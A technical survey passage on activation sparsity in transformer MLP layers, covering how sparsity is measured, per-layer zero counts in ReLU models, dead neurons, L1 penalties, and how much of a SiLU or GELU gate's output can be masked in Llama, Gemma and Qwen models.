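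Another advantage of CETT over rules applied to raw activations is that it doesn't depend on how a neuron's scale is divided between its up and output vectors, because it multiplies each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector. If the up vector of the fifth neuron in the worked example were four times as long and its output vector a quarter as long, the model would compute the same function, but the neuron's activation would be 0.2 instead of 0.05, and the sparsity at a threshold of 0.1 would drop from 50% to 37.5%. Top-p, the participation ratio and the Gini index are also affected by this kind of rescaling.

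Luo and colleagues compared CETT with exact zeros, top-k and a global threshold on models they had trained, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. At the same sparsity, CETT gave the lowest perplexity. They then raised the permitted error until perplexity was 1% above that of the full model. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, 61% fewer neurons were active by this rule than by a count of non-zero values. So even when a model has exact zeros, counting them misses the many non-zero neurons that contribute little at a given token.

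### Tokens, neurons and batches

Applying a threshold or other rule for which values count as active gives a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, where each cell is either active or inactive. Sparsity per token is the share of inactive cells in a row. Activation frequency is the share of active cells in a column. Use per batch is the share of columns with at least one active cell in a given stretch of text.

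The average frequency over neurons always equals the average share of neurons active per token, because both are the share of ticked cells in the whole table. Use per batch is not fixed by either. If a neuron fires on 3% of tokens, and firings are independent, the chance that it fires at least once in 100 tokens is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A layer can therefore be 97% sparse at every token and still use nearly all its neurons within a paragraph. Another layer with the same sparsity may never use more than a handful. Consider two layers of 100 neurons each:

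| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| neurons | 3 always on, 97 never on | 100, each on at 3% of tokens |
| average sparsity per token | 97% | 97% |
| frequency of each neuron | 100% or 0% | 3% |
| neurons used in 100 tokens | 3% | about 95% |

In layer A, the same three neurons are active at every token, so the pattern of active neurons carries no information about the text, though the sizes of their activations may. In layer B, the pattern changes from token to token and could reflect the text's content.

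A small ReLU model nearly shows this contrast. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer ungated model with 32,768 neurons per layer and counted the neurons with non-zero activations. In the first layer, 4.1% of neurons were active at an average token and 13.3% were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. In the last layer, the figures were 3.0% and 95.6%. Among neurons that fired at all in a 512-token text, the median neuron in the first layer fired on 13.5% of tokens, and the most active tenth fired on nearly 95% or more. In the last layer, the median was 0.6%.

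A model can leave some neurons unused even when the number active at each token is fixed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes models in which exactly K neurons per layer are active at each token. It reports a negligible share of dead neurons for blocks with a width multiplier of up to 32, but at a multiplier of 64, the share was 15.7% with K = 16 and 22.9% with K = 8.

The assumption that neurons fire independently is also far from true in real models. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons stay unused as a text goes on. In OPT-6.7B, an ungated ReLU model, about 97% of activations are zero at each token. If every neuron fired independently at the same 3% rate, only about 1% would still be unused after 150 tokens (0.97¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01), but the measured share was about 50%.

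Mirzadeh and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the model reuses neurons from one token to the next, and they use this reuse to speed up text generation. The gap may arise because neurons respond to the topic of the text and so fire in bursts, or because some neurons fire much more often than others in every text. In layer A of the example, 97% of neurons never fire, whatever the topic. Comparing how often each neuron fires in different texts would distinguish these explanations.

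The share of neurons that activate at least once in a batch depends on the batch's size, so it should be reported with a token count, as should the share of dead neurons.

### What a layer without structure would score

Random numbers score above zero on most of these measures, so sparsity does not by itself show that neurons are specialised. A gate pre-activation is a sum of many products, and such sums tend to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution if the products are roughly independent. A Gaussian centred on zero is negative half the time, so a ReLU gate with random weights would give about 50% exact zeros.

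The share of gates that are zero rises quickly as the mean shifts below zero. It is 84% when the mean is one standard deviation below zero, and it reaches the 97% found in OPT-6.7B at about 1.9 standard deviations. Training may well have produced such a shift, but a shift alone doesn't show that any neuron responds selectively to a particular kind of text.

Multiplying the gate value by the up value concentrates the activations further. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies in rare, extreme values. For a variable with mean zero, it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. Any Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If we multiply two independent variables, the averages of their powers multiply too, so the product of two independent mean-zero Gaussians has a kurtosis of 3 × 3 = 9. A kurtosis of 9 in neuron activations is therefore no more than random gate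 and up vectors would produce. The same caution applies to other comparisons with a Gaussian, such as the Wasserstein distance between a neuron's distribution and a Gaussian one.

The table extends the calculation to very long vectors of independent random values. The middle column represents a bilinear block, which has no nonlinear function, and the last column represents a ReLU-gated block.

| Measure | One Gaussian | Product of two Gaussians | ReLU of a Gaussian times a Gaussian |
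|---|---|---|---|
| exact zeros | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| top-p at 0.9 | 35% | 48% | 74% |
| participation ratio, as a share of entries | 64% | 41% | 20% |
| kurtosis | 3 | 9 | 18 |

By top-p, a ReLU-gated block filled with random numbers is thus 74% sparse, more than the worked vector at 62.5%. SiLU has no single baseline because it behaves differently at different input scales. It is almost a straight line near zero, so small pre-activations give results close to the middle column. It resembles ReLU for large pre-activations, so the results approach the last column. The baseline for a SiLU model therefore has to use the spread of pre-activations in that model.

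Training itself can also produce sparsity when there is nothing to learn. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports experiments that replaced the images in a handwritten-digit dataset with random pixels and the labels with random classes. In the version that generated new random examples throughout training, the network never did better than guessing, yet its share of non-zero activations fell close to zero, well below the 50% expected from random weights. The data contained no regularity that could explain this sparsity.

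For a trained model, an analyst can build a closer baseline from the recording by combining each token's gate values with the up values from another token chosen at random. If every neuron uses the same random pairing, this preserves how each neuron's gate and up values are distributed and which gates open together, and removes only the relation between gate and up values at the same token. Any difference in top-p or kurtosis between the real and shuffled activations then comes from that relation.

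### What to report with a sparsity figure

A reader can compare two sparsity figures only if each comes with:

- the model, the text and the positions counted, including how the analyst treated start tokens, spikes and padding
- the quantity measured, and whether it includes the length of the output vector
- the rule and its parameter, such as "top-p at 0.9"
- the set of values to which the rule applies, such as one layer at one token
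- whether the figure describes tokens, neurons or a batch, with the number of tokens in the batch
- the spread across tokens and layers as well as the average
- the score of a random or shuffled baseline

Pooling values across layers can change the sparsity figure. Suppose one layer has the worked vector and another has the same vector multiplied by 100. Top-p at 0.9 gives 62.5% sparsity when applied to each layer separately. When applied to all 16 values at once, it keeps only the three largest entries of the scaled vector and gives 81%.

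Averages can also hide large differences between tokens. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU-gated model with a penalty on large activations. On average, a token activated fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer, but the highest count for a single token was often more than ten times the layer's average. The first few tokens of a text activated far more neurons than later ones, so the same model would look less sparse on short texts than on long ones.

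It is also safest to give the raw count. For a version of the model trained without the penalty, Cetin and colleagues report "more than 20% sparsity" with 911 neurons active. Since 911 is about 16% of 5,632, about 84% of the values are zero, and a reader who saw only the 20% figure would badly underestimate the sparsity.

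## Sparsity by layer in models with exact zeros

Most evidence on how sparsity varies between layers comes from ReLU models, because counting their zeros doesn't require a threshold. Older studies mostly used ungated blocks, and detailed counts for gated ReLU models are recent.

### Early counts in ungated models

In 2022, *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reported counts for two ungated ReLU transformers. T5-Base is a language model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, trained to fill gaps in text from C4, a large collection of web text. ViT-B/16 is a 12-layer image classifier that normally uses GELU. The researchers replaced GELU with ReLU, which lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

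On average, about 3% of the neurons in a T5-Base layer were active for a given token (the paper gives both 2.7% and 3.0%), and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The average for ViT-B/16 was 6.3%. In both models, the first few and last few layers were denser than the layers between them. T5's sparsity by layer was almost the same on text it had not trained on as on its training text.

Larger versions of T5 were sparser. In a T5 with 32 encoder layers, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, a level that no layer of the shallower versions reached. Widening the MLP block also lowered the percentage of neurons active at each token, but it raised their number.

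The researchers also measured how often each neuron fired, to check whether the same few were active at every token. In the first encoder layer of T5-Base, over 409,600 tokens of C4, about 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than 10% of tokens, and a few fired on around half. The least active fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four, so the layer had no dead neurons. The other layers looked similar.

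### Dead neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, Meta's family of ungated ReLU models, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The models were run on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal texts, forum posts and other material. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they never fired. The dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, and the second half had almost none. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often, though the 350-million-parameter model did not follow this pattern.

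Sample size can't explain the contrast with T5, because the T5 sample was about fifty times smaller and more neurons appear dead in a smaller sample. In OPT, "dead" means only that a neuron never activated in the sample, and Voita and colleagues accept that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in it.

They also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text contains, and others that switch on and off over fixed ranges of positions. Excerpts taken from the middle of documents and fed in without their original positions would give the wrong firing frequencies for these neurons.

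Many of the living neurons in the first half respond to a narrow set of inputs. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time that any of one to five particular tokens appears, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firings. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors among more than two million neurons. One responds to "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. For over 80% of token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron, so the neuron lowers the score of the token the model has just read.

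### Two ways for a layer to be sparse

The share of neurons active at a token is the product of two quantities:

share active per token = share of neurons in use × average frequency of the neurons in use

A layer is sparse if either factor is small. In the six-layer ungated model that Wild and Anderson trained on C4, some layers are sparse because of one factor and some because of the other. The last column of the table is their per-token figure divided by their per-batch figure, for batches of 8,192 tokens.

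| Layer | Active per token | In use in a batch | Average frequency of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

In the first layer, 96% of gate activations are zero, and in the last layer, 97% are. Removing the unused neurons from both layers would lower the first layer's figure to 69% but leave the last layer's at 97%.

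The first and last layers also became sparse in different ways. In the first training batch, 97% of the first layer's neurons fired at least once, but 84% of all its neurons later turned off. In the last layer, only 4% of neurons turned off, and 12% were inactive at the start but later turned on.

How much the layers differ depends on the training settings. Across four learning rates, the share of neurons in use ranged from 13% to 37% in the first layer and from 88% to 99% in the last. The first layer had the smallest share in every run.

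### Squared ReLU and gated ReLU

In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted zeros in two ungated models that use squared ReLU, which is ReLU followed by squaring. They counted after the squaring, which in their number format turns a positive value into zero only if it is smaller than about 10⁻²⁰, so the counts are comparable with those for ordinary ReLU.

The first model was a 12-layer NanoGPT with 162 million parameters. Its sparsity was about 50% before training, as expected from random weights, and rose to about 82% over some 3,300 training steps. These figures were measured on about 4.2 million tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset. The second model was Nemotron-H-8B, a pretrained NVIDIA model whose 24 MLP blocks alternate with attention blocks and Mamba blocks (another way of moving information between positions). On about a million tokens of FineWeb, its MLP blocks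 averaged 92.7% zeros, leaving about 1,560 of 21,504 neurons active.

That average was steady across texts: the least sparse of 256 sequences had 91.8% zeros. Single layers varied more. Of the seven MLP blocks for which Zhu and colleagues give figures, the one nearest the input had 97.2% zeros, one about halfway through had 86.5%, and the last had 93.6%, with 87.9% in its least sparse sequence.

Model size is a poor guide to sparsity when comparing models from different families. The NanoGPT model and T5-Base both have a residual stream 768 entries wide, yet one has 82% zeros and the other 97%. They differ in training task, training length and activation function, any of which could affect sparsity.

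Cetin and colleagues, of Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained a gated 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model without a penalty, and about 84% of its activations are zero. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) tried to combine ReLU's zeros with SiLU's slightly better predictions. For most of training, they applied either SiLU or ReLU at random to each negative gate pre-activation in their gated models, then used only ReLU for the last 5% of steps. The table gives the loss on held-out text and code (lower is better) for the version in which the random choice was SiLU 30% of the time.

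| Gate during training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| random choice, then ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 |

The mixed method closes about 60% of the gap between ReLU and SiLU in the smaller model and about 75% in the larger one. The last 5% of training is essential. Without it, switching the 1.5-billion-parameter model to ReLU after training gave a loss of 2.305, far worse than training with ReLU from the start. Lomeli and colleagues report that the average share of zeros with ReLU gates can exceed 90%, depending on the setting.

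### Past 99% with a penalty

Cetin and colleagues made activations much sparser by adding an L1 penalty to the training loss. The penalty is a coefficient times the average magnitude of activations over all neurons, tokens and layers. They trained gated ReLU models on FineWeb with eight values of the coefficient and recommend 2 × 10⁻⁵. At that value, a token in the 1.5-billion-parameter model activated on average 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer, so 99.5% of activations were zero.

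The table compares versions of that model. Accuracy is the mean over seven multiple-choice tests, and cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity.

| Gate and penalty | Active neurons | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 47.1% | 2.240 |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| ReLU, recommended penalty | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |

Cetin and colleagues describe the performance loss from the recommended penalty as negligible. This is fair for the test scores, since accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points in any of the four model sizes they tried. But cross-entropy rose by 0.042 (about a 4% rise in perplexity), nearly three times the increase from replacing SiLU with ReLU in the same model. They also report essentially no drop in task performance up to a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but in their own table accuracy at that coefficient is 44.8%, 1.5 points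 below the model without a penalty.

With the coefficient fixed at the recommended value, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 in a model with 8 layers to 24 in one with 38 layers. The MLP blocks are equally wide in all these models, so the percentage of active neurons fell too. Stronger pressure on each layer doesn't explain the extra sparsity, because the penalty is averaged over layers and is therefore weaker per layer in a deeper model. But the deepest model was also trained on four times as much text as the shallowest, so the extra sparsity could be due to depth, longer training, or both.

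Even at the strongest penalty, where tokens activated fewer than one neuron per layer on average, a small share activated several hundred. Over about a million tokens, the recommended model activated the fewest neurons on fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nih" and on the beginnings of contractions such as "couldn", and the most on words such as "Vermont", "formaldehyde" and "enduring".

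Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model does more computation on tokens that carry more information or, at the start of a text, lack context. The examples fit this, because the next token is nearly certain after "couldn" but not after "Vermont". However, they are only the extremes of the list. A direct test would compare the number of active neurons with how well the model predicts the next token, across all tokens and holding position fixed.

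### The same sparsity with and without dead neurons

At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of the neurons were dead on average across layers, and stronger penalties produced more dead neurons. A neuron counted as dead if it did not fire during one training step of about a million tokens, which is a looser rule than the OPT study's. Under this rule, a neuron that fires at random, once per million tokens on average, would count as dead about a third of the time.

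Cetin and colleagues tried two ways to prevent neurons from dying. In the first, they shrank each dead neuron's gate vector by 10% after every training step and added a little random noise. This nearly eliminated dead neurons, and the average number of active neurons stayed at 29. Accuracy was 46.6% and cross-entropy 2.298, compared with 46.2% and 2.297 with the dead neurons. In the second, they trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty and then raised it gradually. This also prevented most deaths, but the model ended with 108 active neurons per token, even though the final penalty coefficient was 15 times the recommended one.

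The first experiment produced two equally sparse models, one with over 30% of its neurons dead and the other using nearly all of them. Measuring how often each neuron fires distinguishes the two. The average neuron fires on 29 / 5,632, or about 0.5%, of tokens in both models. But if 30% of neurons are dead, the rest fire on about 0.7% of tokens on average, and a histogram of the frequencies has a separate group at zero.

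Leaving out dead neurons would lower the sparsity in this case only from 99.5% to 99.3%, because the remaining neurons fire so rarely. In the first layer of Wild and Anderson's model, it lowered sparsity from 96% to 69%. The effect depends on how often the remaining neurons fire, so an analyst has to calculate it for each layer.

A neuron that fires rarely is not necessarily selective. A neuron that fired on a random 0.5% of tokens could have the same frequency as one that fired only on place names. Firing frequency is enough to identify unused neurons and neurons that are almost always on, but finding out what a rarely active neuron responds to requires looking at the tokens it fires on, as Voita and colleagues did for token detectors.

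### Why zeros appear without a penalty

The ordinary training objective does not reward zeros, yet every ReLU model above ended training with far more than the 50% zeros that random weights give. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* tests whether the training data could cause this sparsity. Natural images and text contain regularities, and a model might represent each input with the few neurons that match it.

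To test this, the researchers trained ViT-B/16 on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images. When they replaced 50% or 70% of the labels with random ones, the model became sparser. When all the labels were random, the first five layers became sparser and the other seven denser, but no layer had more than 10% of its neurons active. Replacing the images with random pixels gave a similar result. In a third version, they generated new random images and labels throughout training so that the model could not memorise them. The fifth to eighth layers each had about 10% to 20% of their neurons active.

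These experiments show that sparsity can arise without meaningful data, and in a model too small to memorise its data. The middle layers were considerably denser when there was nothing to learn, so part of the sparsity of a normally trained model could still reflect structure in what it learned.

The paper's own proposal is that the first steps of training push activations down whatever the data. The argument is short. Suppose a network's output is f = Σⱼ aⱼ oⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and oⱼ its output vector, and the loss is half the squared distance between f and a target y. For an active neuron i, the gradient of the loss with respect to aᵢ is

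oᵢ · (f − y) = aᵢ‖oᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ (oᵢ · oⱼ) − oᵢ · y.

Before training, the output vectors are random and unrelated to one another and to the target, so the last two terms average to zero. The first term is positive, so gradient descent tends to lower aᵢ. In effect, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to add less noise. The paper proves the same result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The calculation also applies to a gated block, where the average gradient with respect to the gate value is the product of the gate value, the square of the up value and the average of ‖oᵢ‖². This product is positive or zero.

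This is a plausible start, but it leaves most of the process unexplained. The theorem holds only at initialisation, because training soon makes the output vectors depend on the targets. It also covers only a ReLU layer directly before the final output, whereas most MLP blocks have many layers after them. Finally, it predicts smaller activations, which need not be zeros. Training has to move pre-activations below zero to produce zeros, whereas halving a neuron's gate vector only halves its activation, without changing which tokens activate it.

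Wild and Anderson's results suggest how a block with no bias terms could become sparse. In their untrained model, 12.5% of the last layer's neurons did not fire once in 8,192 tokens. If the vectors entering that layer pointed in unrelated directions, nearly every neuron would have fired on some of them. The vectors must therefore share a component, and a neuron whose input weights point against that component will have a negative pre-activation on almost every token. Training could silence a neuron by turning its weights further against the shared component, though no one in these studies has tested whether this happens.

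Another explanation is that neurons die by accident. ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, so an unusually large update could push a neuron's input below zero for every token, and its own weights would then stop receiving gradient. Wild and Anderson argue against this explanation. Dead neurons can recover, because changes in earlier layers alter their input. Also, few neurons in the first layer died in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest and accidents should have been most common, while many died later.

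Their comparison of learning rates is less clear. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.002 and then to 0.003 cut the share of first-layer neurons in use from 37% to 25% and then 13%, as the accident explanation predicts, but at 0.005 the share rose to 20%. In the penalised models of Cetin and colleagues, most of the neurons that died did so within about the first 1,000 steps. Neurons may well die for different reasons in different models. Dead neurons cannot be the general cause of sparsity, since T5 had none and the model with repaired neurons was as sparse as the one without repairs.

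### Reading the layer profiles

The models do not share a common profile. The table gives the layers with the most active neurons per token.

| Model | Gated | Zeros | Densest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | no | 97% | first few and last few |
| ViT-B/16 | no | 94% | first few and last few |
| Six-layer C4 model | no | 95% | second to fourth |
| 1.5-billion model, no penalty | yes | 84% | around layer 13 of 28 |
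| 1.5-billion model, recommended penalty | yes | 99.5% | around layer 6 of 28 |
| 1.5-billion model, strongest penalty | yes | over 99.9% | around layer 2, and the last |

In the last three rows of the table, the peak moves from layer 13 to layer 6 to layer 2 as the penalty grows, although the models have the same architecture and training data. Cetin and colleagues note that the peak in the recommended model matches earlier suggestions that much of a model's reasoning and recall of knowledge takes place in the early-middle layers. The shift makes this hard to accept as an explanation. Either the reasoning moves with the peak, or the number of active neurons is not a good guide to where reasoning happens. The penalty also depends on the size of activations, so a layer can reduce it by shortening its up vectors and lengthening its output vectors, without closing any gates. Layers may differ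 in how far they do this.

Voita and colleagues explain the dead neurons in the first half of OPT by the number of concepts each layer has to represent. Early layers deal with shallow patterns such as particular words, which are few enough for the model to give some of them their own neurons and still have neurons left over. Later layers deal with meanings, which far outnumber the neurons, so each neuron has to represent several and fires more often. The token detectors support the claim about early layers. The dead neurons can't be used to test the explanation, because Voita and colleagues count them in its favour whether they are truly dead or respond to very rare patterns.

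Wild and Anderson interpret their profile in almost the opposite way. They suggest that in the first layer, where the neurons in use fire often, information lies mainly in how large the activations are. In the last two layers, where neurons fire rarely, it may lie more in which neurons are on. Both studies find the most unused neurons in early layers. In OPT, the layers with the most dead neurons are also those whose remaining neurons fire least often. In the six-layer model, the first layer has the most unused neurons, but its remaining neurons fire the most.

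Part of this disagreement may come from the different sample sizes. A neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens would usually count as unused in a batch of 8,192 tokens but as living in a sample of 20 million, where it would lower the average frequency of the living neurons. The models also differ greatly in depth and width. Measuring both models on samples of the same size would show how much of the disagreement remains.

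Another interpretation is that the unused neurons are spare capacity. Wild and Anderson tested this in two ways. At step 50,000 of a million-step run, they identified the neurons that were silent in one batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy didn't measurably change, but silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse. So far, the result fits the spare-capacity interpretation.

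They then trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the same layer of the first model had ended up using. The new model still left neurons unused. Its first layer used only 18% of its reduced width, and the other layers used about the same shares as in the first model. The new model also performed substantially worse. The first model's unused neurons were therefore needed at the start of training, though not late in it. This may be because a wider layer starts with more random neurons for training to select from, so the ones it keeps are better.

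## How much of a smooth gate's output can be dropped

Counting zeros reveals little in models with SiLU or GELU gates. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *CATS Blog* reports that nearly 99.9% of neurons are active in models such as Llama and Mistral. Many of the values are small, however. An analyst can set the small values to zero while the model runs and check whether it still performs its tasks. This test measures how much of the gate's output the model can do without, which may differ from the share of neurons that a ReLU gate would switch off.

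### Thresholding gate values

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *CATS*. They passed 500 samples of web text through Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and saw that values in the MLP blocks clustered around zero. For each layer, they chose a threshold from the magnitudes of the gate values. For 50% sparsity, the threshold was the median magnitude, and for 70% it was about 0.15. They set gate values with magnitudes below the threshold to zero and left the rest unchanged.

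The table gives average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tests, with no retraining. Random guessing would score about 34%.

| Gate values set to zero | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| 70% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 43.7% | 47.6% |

Lee and colleagues say that Mistral and Llama 2 keep about 99% of their original performance when half their gate values are dropped. Their own figures are slightly lower, at 98.5% for Mistral and 97.6% for Llama 2, but these are still small losses. With 90% dropped, both models lost most of their ability. A short round of fine-tuning on 1% of the weights brought the versions with 70% dropped close to the originals.

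The clustering around zero is weak evidence by itself. Even in a long vector of random Gaussian values centred on zero, the half of the entries closest to zero holds only about 7% of the squared norm. The accuracy figures are more informative because they measure how well the model performs without the small values.

### Critical sparsity

Lee and colleagues fixed the sparsity in advance and measured the resulting loss in accuracy. Szatkowski and colleagues instead looked for the critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its unmasked accuracy. If a model averages 70% on a set of tests without masking, its critical sparsity is the largest share of entries that can be dropped while it still averages at least 69.3%.

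The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which vector to mask and a value of p.
2. Apply the top-p rule at every layer and token, set the dropped entries to zero, and let the model continue from there.
3. Run the tests, recording the accuracy and the average share of entries set to zero.
4. Repeat with other values of p until the point where accuracy falls below 99% is clear.

The procedure needs no retraining and no thresholds tuned on sample text. Szatkowski and colleagues applied it separately to the gate values, the up values, the neuron activations and the block's input, which is the normalised residual stream. Their nine tests cover school science (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ), common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), trivia (TriviaQA) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). The prompts contained no worked examples.

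The table gives the critical sparsity of the thirteen pretrained models, averaged over the tests. The Gemma models have GELU gates, and the others have SiLU gates.

| Model | Neuron activations | Gate values | Up values | Block input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% | 33% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 29% | 40% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 42% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% | 42% | 51% |
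| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 27% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% | 26% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71% | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 48% | 52% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 40% | 52% | 54% |

In all thirteen models, the neuron activations tolerate the most masking, 18 to 32 percentage points more than the gate values. In nine of the models, the gate values tolerate the least of the four. This is surprising if one expects the gate to determine which neurons matter.

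Gemma 3 27B is the only model tested whose gate values tolerate more masking than both its up values and its input. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that masking gates may work better than masking inputs in models above roughly 30 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 32B does not support this, since its gates tolerate 14 points less masking than its inputs. Massive activations, which inflate the top-p sparsity of some layers in Gemma 3 27B, may also contribute to that model's result. Its GELU gate does not fully explain the result, since the two smallest Gemma models also use GELU and their gate values tolerate the least masking.

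### Why a small gate value is a poor guide

Three of the four columns describe the same operation. Setting a neuron's gate value or its up value to zero also sets its activation to zero. The three masks differ only in which neurons they remove. Llama 3.1 8B can therefore do without 52% of its neurons at a typical token if the mask chooses them by activation, but only 28% if it chooses them by gate value. (Masking the input is a different operation, since every neuron reads from the input.)

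The length of the vector that neuron i writes is

|f(gᵢ · x)| × |uᵢ · x| × ‖oᵢ‖.

If neuron i's gate value has a magnitude below ε, the vector it adds to the block's output has a length below ε × |uᵢ · x| × ‖oᵢ‖. This bound is useful only if the up value, uᵢ · x, is also bounded, and nothing in the architecture keeps it small. Suppose a layer's threshold is 0.15. The mask removes a neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and an up value of 12, whose activation is 1.2, but keeps one with a gate value of 1 and an up value of 0.2, whose activation is only 0.2.

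The shape of SiLU may make this worse. For any pre-activation between −2.5 and −0.5, the gate value has a magnitude between 0.19 and 0.28. Neurons in that range have nearly equal gate values, so the ranking of their activations depends almost entirely on the up values. A mask based on gate values ranks these neurons by small differences that barely affect their activations.

### Model size and later training

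Critical sparsity tends to rise with model size. In Gemma 3, it rises for neuron activations from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. The number of neurons the model has to keep per layer still grows, from about 3,400 of 6,912 to about 5,600 of 21,504, because the blocks are wider. Larger models also pass the test at lower values of p, so they need a smaller fraction of both the entries and the summed magnitude.

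The trend is much less regular in Qwen2.5, where the 3-billion-parameter model tolerates more masking than the 7- and 32-billion ones. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this to depth and width growing unevenly across the family. For example, the 7-billion model has fewer layers than the 3-billion one but much wider blocks.

Training a model to follow instructions can change the result by ten percentage points or more. It raised the droppable share of neuron activations from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and from 52% to 62% in Llama 3.1 8B. The share fell in four of the six Qwen2.5 models, including from 71% to 60% in the 3-billion-parameter model, although Szatkowski and colleagues describe the difference between pretrained and instruction-tuned models as consistent across architectures.

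Some of these swings may be measurement noise. Accuracy declines slowly at first as sparsity rises, so a small change in accuracy can move the 99% point a long way. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so for a model that answers half of them correctly, 1% of its score is about six questions.

### Redundant for which tasks

Critical sparsity varies from test to test. Models tend to tolerate more masking of activations on tests where they score well, though Szatkowski and colleagues found no clear rule. They measured LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that starts from a fully masked text and fills it in over many steps. The critical sparsity of its neuron activations was 51% on WinoGrande and 83% on PIQA, with an average of 68% over ten tests. LLaDA-8B has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B, and Szatkowski and colleagues consider its average substantially higher than those of Llama models,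 but the averages come from different sets of tests. On three tests that they ran on both LLaDA and Llama 3.1 8B, LLaDA's critical sparsity was only slightly higher.

They conclude that thresholds tuned on one dataset may fail on another task. Critical sparsity, likewise, may not be a property of the model alone. A multiple-choice score changes only if the masked model ranks a different answer highest, so the model's predictions can shift a good deal before the score does. When Szatkowski and colleagues masked the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, its score on a test of general knowledge fell sharply because it wrote longer answers and ran past the length limit, an effect that short answers would have hidden. On a mathematics test, the same model was slightly more robust than the version without long reasoning.

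The mask changes at every token, and a neuron dropped at one token may have the largest activation at the next, so a critical sparsity of 52% does not mean that 52% of the neurons do nothing. The dropped neurons' contributions can also add up to a large one even if each is negligible. In Llama 3.1 8B, 52% of a layer is about 7,400 neurons. If each added a vector of length 0.01 in an unrelated direction, their sum would have a length of about 0.01 × √7,400, or 0.86. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the length would be 74. When a model passes the test, removing the whole sum has little effect on its answers, either because the sum was small or irrelevant to them, or because the remaining neurons supply the same information. Telling these cases apart requires ablating chosen neurons.

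### Layers, experts and effective rank

Szatkowski and colleagues found that the active experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, tolerated about as much masking as dense models do. This was true even though the model already leaves most of its neurons unused at each token, sending it to only 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. The average sparsity over experts changed little from one layer to the next, but within a layer some experts were far sparser than the rest. The averages were also nearly the same on every test, unlike in the dense models. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that differences between tests cancel out over so many experts. OLMoE-7B-A1B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, was just as stable between tests, but its experts were less sparse and varied less.

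In LLaDA, the earliest and latest layers were the sparsest, whereas in T5, a ReLU model, the first and last few layers had the most active neurons. But the two profiles measure different things. The T5 figures count zeros, while Szatkowski and colleagues applied one value of p to every LLaDA layer, so a high figure means that a few large entries hold most of that layer's summed magnitude. This doesn't show that the model could tolerate losing more from that layer than from another. Masking one layer at a time would test that.

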